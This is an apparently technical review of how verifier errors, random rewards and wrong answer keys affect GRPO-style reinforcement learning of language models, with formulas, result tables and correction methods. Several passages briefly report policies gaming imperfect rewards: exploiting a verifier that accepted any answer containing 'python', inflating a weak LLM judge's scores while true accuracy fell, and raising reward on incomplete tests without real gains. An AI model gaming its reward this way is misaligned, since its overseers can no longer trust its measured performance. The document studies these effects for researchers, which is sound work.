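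A perfect verifier would give 1 − p and −p. Random errors therefore multiply the expected update by

J = TPR − FPR.

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, J is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. In the multiples-of-3 problem, where p is 0.4, the average reward is 0.48. A right answer's average advantage is then 0.9 − 0.48 = 0.42, compared with 0.6 with a perfect verifier, and a wrong answer's is 0.2 − 0.48 = −0.28, compared with −0.4. The update still points in the right direction but is only 70% as large. Its noise hardly changes, so matching the signal-to-noise ratio of a perfect verifier takes about 1/J² ≈ 2 times as many answers. On MATH-500, the rule-based checker has a J of 0.90 and the language model has a J of 0.50.

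Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run with GRPO. Let w be the policy's chance of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Dividing by σ makes the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers J/σ. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, w changes at the rate

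−η × (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)².

Every factor here except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the outcome. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear however noisy the verifier is, and its errors only slow training. If J is zero, the policy has no tendency to change. If J is below zero, wrong answers earn more on average than right ones and eventually replace them. With a KL penalty, training instead settles where the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. A smaller J leaves that balance closer to the starting policy, so extra training can't make up for the noise.

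Rad and colleagues tested the prediction on Python tasks with Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They flipped the test results at random and trained for two passes through the data without a KL penalty.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
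| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction changed where the theory predicted, and with J at 0.7 the policy gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 from clean training. The runs were too short to show whether noisy training would eventually match clean training. The collapse at J = −0.1 was much faster than expected for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suspect that failing policies wrote longer answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, lowering J further.

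The two runs at J = 0.3 differ partly because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. For a question that the policy solves 13% of the time, with eight answers per group as in these runs, the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is about 25% larger when the verifier's only errors are rejections of right answers than it is in the other run.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

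In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using several kinds of reward, and found large gains from both random rewards and wrong answer keys. If J alone determined the result, random rewards would have taught the policy nothing and wrong answer keys would have ruined it. For the wrong-answer reward, they took the untrained model's most common answer to each question, kept only the questions where that answer was wrong, and rewarded the policy for reproducing it.

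The size of the gains depends on the starting score, which is disputed. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned the baselines in this and similar papers, and Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a commentary that shares the title of Shao's paper, gives 64.3% instead. The last column shows the gains recalculated from that figure.

| What earned the reward | Reported gain | Gain from a 64.3% baseline |
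|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points | 14.2 points |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A wrong answer that the untrained model favoured | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Measured against the higher baseline, rewards assigned by coin toss produce less than half the gain that correct rewards do, down from nearly three quarters against the lower baseline, and the format reward produces no gain.

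Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to the model's existing habit of writing Python code. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with only 28% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a similarly useful habit, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

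### Why a coin toss can change a policy

Random rewards have an expected policy gradient of zero, so something else must have shifted the model towards code. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, the limit on each update that GRPO shares with PPO. Suppose the limit is 20% in either direction. A token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72, but it can't reach its upper limit of 1.08 because no probability exceeds 1. Clipping can therefore block decreases in this token's probability but not increases. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both limits. Random updates thus tend to make common behaviour more common, which helps only if that behaviour is good.

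Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test the algorithms themselves. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's performance stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, as the theory requires. It changed considerably with PPO and GRPO, and GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. GRPO also drifted towards whichever option was more likely at the start in a toy problem with two equally good choices, which involved no language or reasoning. Shao and colleagues likewise saw no reliable improvement after they removed clipping.

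Clipping is not the only candidate explanation for the gains from random rewards. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that, with such rewards, clipping mainly changes the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. Gupta and Joshi report that the paper found the clipping bias too small to provide a learning signal, and that it also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

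Another possibility is that Qwen may have memorised the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly completed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the Qwen model on newly generated calculations. Only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random and wrong rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards, for which J is −1, made performance collapse.

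The debate was still unresolved in October 2026, when *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) described random-reward training on prompts of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompts also included an instruction to solve a maths problem. Gains from random rewards evidently depend on what the starting model can already do and what the prompt elicits, so they are little evidence of how many wrong verdicts a checker can give before training fails.

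### Flipping a fifth of the verdicts

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured that tolerance by training Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and three tests per answer. In their main experiment, each time a problem came up, they inverted every test result for its whole group of answers with some probability. The version first published in April reported losses of at most 2 points at noise rates up to 15%. The table gives the best scores from a later, larger set of runs. Each score is the average share of tests passed, minus a small deduction for badly formatted answers.

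| Groups inverted | J | Best score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0% | – |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4% | 0.6 points |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6% | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0% | 2.1 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7% | 8.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9% | 30.1 |

Using each run's best score overstates performance in every run, but scores at two fixed late checkpoints also show a drop of less than 1 point with up to 20% noise, and of 2.0 points at 30%. With only 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the true drop at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points.

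Inverting every verdict in a group is a mild error. It reverses every advantage in the group, so if 20% of groups are inverted, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one. If all 16 answers in a group are right, the update is zero with or without the inversion. Errors in individual verdicts are more disruptive. If the checker rejects one of 16 right answers, GRPO gives that answer an advantage of −3.87. At a 10% error rate, 81% of all-right groups contain at least one rejection. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, flipping individual answers or tests 10% of the time lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points on two models, although most of these settings had only one or two runs.

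### Wrong answers that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had treated as wrong and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the key's answer written in a different form.

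To clean the full set, Zhu and Kang had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each question. They then used a symbolic checker and a second language model to compare the supposedly wrong answers with these lists. They removed 16.4% of the data. A final inspection of 100 samples found no mistakes by the second model, which puts its error rate below about 3%.

They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 12,769 remaining questions. Training on wrong answers gave lower accuracy than training on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC. It was also no better than rewarding any boxed answer, and up to 5.6 points worse. A policy has to format its answer properly before it can match any key, right or wrong, so much of what looked like learning from wrong answers was probably learning to box answers.

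Random answer keys were even worse. When Zhu and Kang replaced each answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the trained model scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one. Unlike a coin-toss reward, a random key almost never rewards a right answer, and GRPO gives a large positive advantage to the rare answer that happens to match.

The model-generated wrong answers lowered the average score on the maths benchmarks more as their share of the data grew, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. The policy's average reward was 149% higher than on clean data, because the wrong answers were its own earlier mistakes and were easy for it to reproduce. Its answers also became less varied, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts per question.

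Zhu and Kang found similar losses from human mistakes in Text2SQL tasks, where a model turns a question in plain language into a database query. They took 600 training examples from BIRD, a widely used data set, and corrected errors in 372 of them. A second person checked every correction. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. This is the strongest evidence that wrong keys matter in practice, since the errors were real and the test set had also been corrected.

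### Do the results conflict?

Plesner and colleagues tested a different kind of error from Zhu and Kang. Each problem in the Python runs came up about 33 times. At a noise rate of 20%, its rewards were inverted about 7 times and correct about 26 times, so right answers still earned more reward on average than wrong ones on practically every problem. A wrong answer key, by contrast, marks the right answer wrong every time the problem comes up.

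Calculating J for each question shows the difference. Suppose the key to the multiples-of-3 problem says 60, which 20% of the policy's answers give, while 40% give 63, the right answer. The verifier accepts none of the right answers and a third of the wrong ones, so J is −0.33 for this question every time. If a fifth of the keys are wrong in this way and the rest are perfect, the average J is 0.73. That is better than the 0.6 from inverting a fifth of the groups at random, but the average doesn't show that training makes the policy worse on the questions with wrong keys.

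*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supports this reading. It trained a policy with the policy's own majority vote as the answer key. Accuracy rose, then fell rapidly as wrong votes reinforced the mistakes that produced them and made later votes worse. Leaving out the questions with wrong votes stabilised training. Plesner and colleagues' tests with language models as verifiers also support this reading. With a weak 4-billion-parameter judge, the scores it gave kept rising while the true score peaked at 70.4% and then declined. The run with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached 87.1%. The two judges also differed in how often they were wrong, so persistence may not be the only reason for the gap.

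Gupta and Joshi reach the same conclusion from the wider literature and add that the policy must be able to find the error. They describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

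Other findings in their review fit less well:

- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although J was 0.4. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% flipped, against 75.9% without noise.
- Independent random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. They used a KL penalty and no clipping, and a short test suggested that restoring clipping would recover about 6 points.
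- Incomplete program tests, which make the same mistakes every time, raised the training reward in a study by C. Zhang without changing accuracy on new problems.

Zhu and Kang's own results also complicate the J account. When every key is wrong, J is negative on every question, yet the policy did not collapse and did about as well as with a format reward. At low error rates, the two camps' findings are closer than their papers' titles suggest, since 10% wrong keys caused a loss of 1.5 points, less than the loss from flipping 10% of individual verdicts.

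The difference between redrawn and repeated errors is therefore a good but unproven explanation of the main disagreement. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same questions at the same error rate, redrawing the errors each time a question appears in one run and keeping them fixed in the other. Neither Plesner and colleagues nor Zhu and Kang ran this test, and the two groups used different tasks, models and numbers of passes through the data. The wider evidence is also limited, because 44 of the 46 studies in the review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

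### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do so. The backward correction replaces the observed reward with

(observed reward − FPR) / J.

If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, the corrected reward is 1.14 for an accepted answer and −0.29 for a rejected one. A right answer then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect verifier. The correction requires knowing both error rates, and it amplifies noise when J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, is small. At J = 0.1, the rewards for accepted and rejected answers are 10 points apart.

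The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of right answers that the verifier rejects. It multiplies each answer's gradient by FNR if the verifier accepts the answer and by FNR − 1 if it rejects it. With an FNR of 0.1, those weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight for a right answer is then 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the average weight for a wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7. The average weight is higher for right answers by J, which is 0.7 here, so the expected update has the correct direction without the method ever dividing by J.

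The backward correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so GRPO's normalisation, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, would undo it. Cai and colleagues therefore skip the normalisation and use the corrected values directly in the update.

During training, a small language model rechecks a sample of rejected answers, and the number it judges correct is used to estimate the false-negative rate. Using this estimate in the forward correction raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over plain rule-based rewards, across four models. Using a language model directly as the judge did worse than the rules every time. Errors in the estimated rate hardly affected the forward correction, but overestimates hurt the backward correction.

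Both corrections also worked in a test where the verifier's error rates varied, although they assume constant rates. The verifier rejected 5% of right answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones, accepted 20% of wrong answers, and always gave the same verdict on the same text. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both kinds of format. Training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2%, and training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%.

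Neither correction can repair a wrong answer key, because both give every accepted answer a higher value than every rejected one. If the key wrongly lists 60 instead of 63, an answer of 60 still gets the higher value. Zhu and Kang gave the forward correction the true noise rates on data with 50% wrong keys, and it still didn't help consistently. Four other modifications of GRPO didn't either. Dr. GRPO and truncated importance sampling remove other biases from the update, DAPO skips groups with identical rewards and loosens the upper clipping limit, and SAPO adapts the clipping. None beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean data. On the uncorrected Text2SQL data, models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on clean data.

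The only remedy for wrong keys that Gupta and Joshi found to work was rechecking the labels, though not necessarily all of them. In the majority-vote experiments, getting correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they picked them at random.
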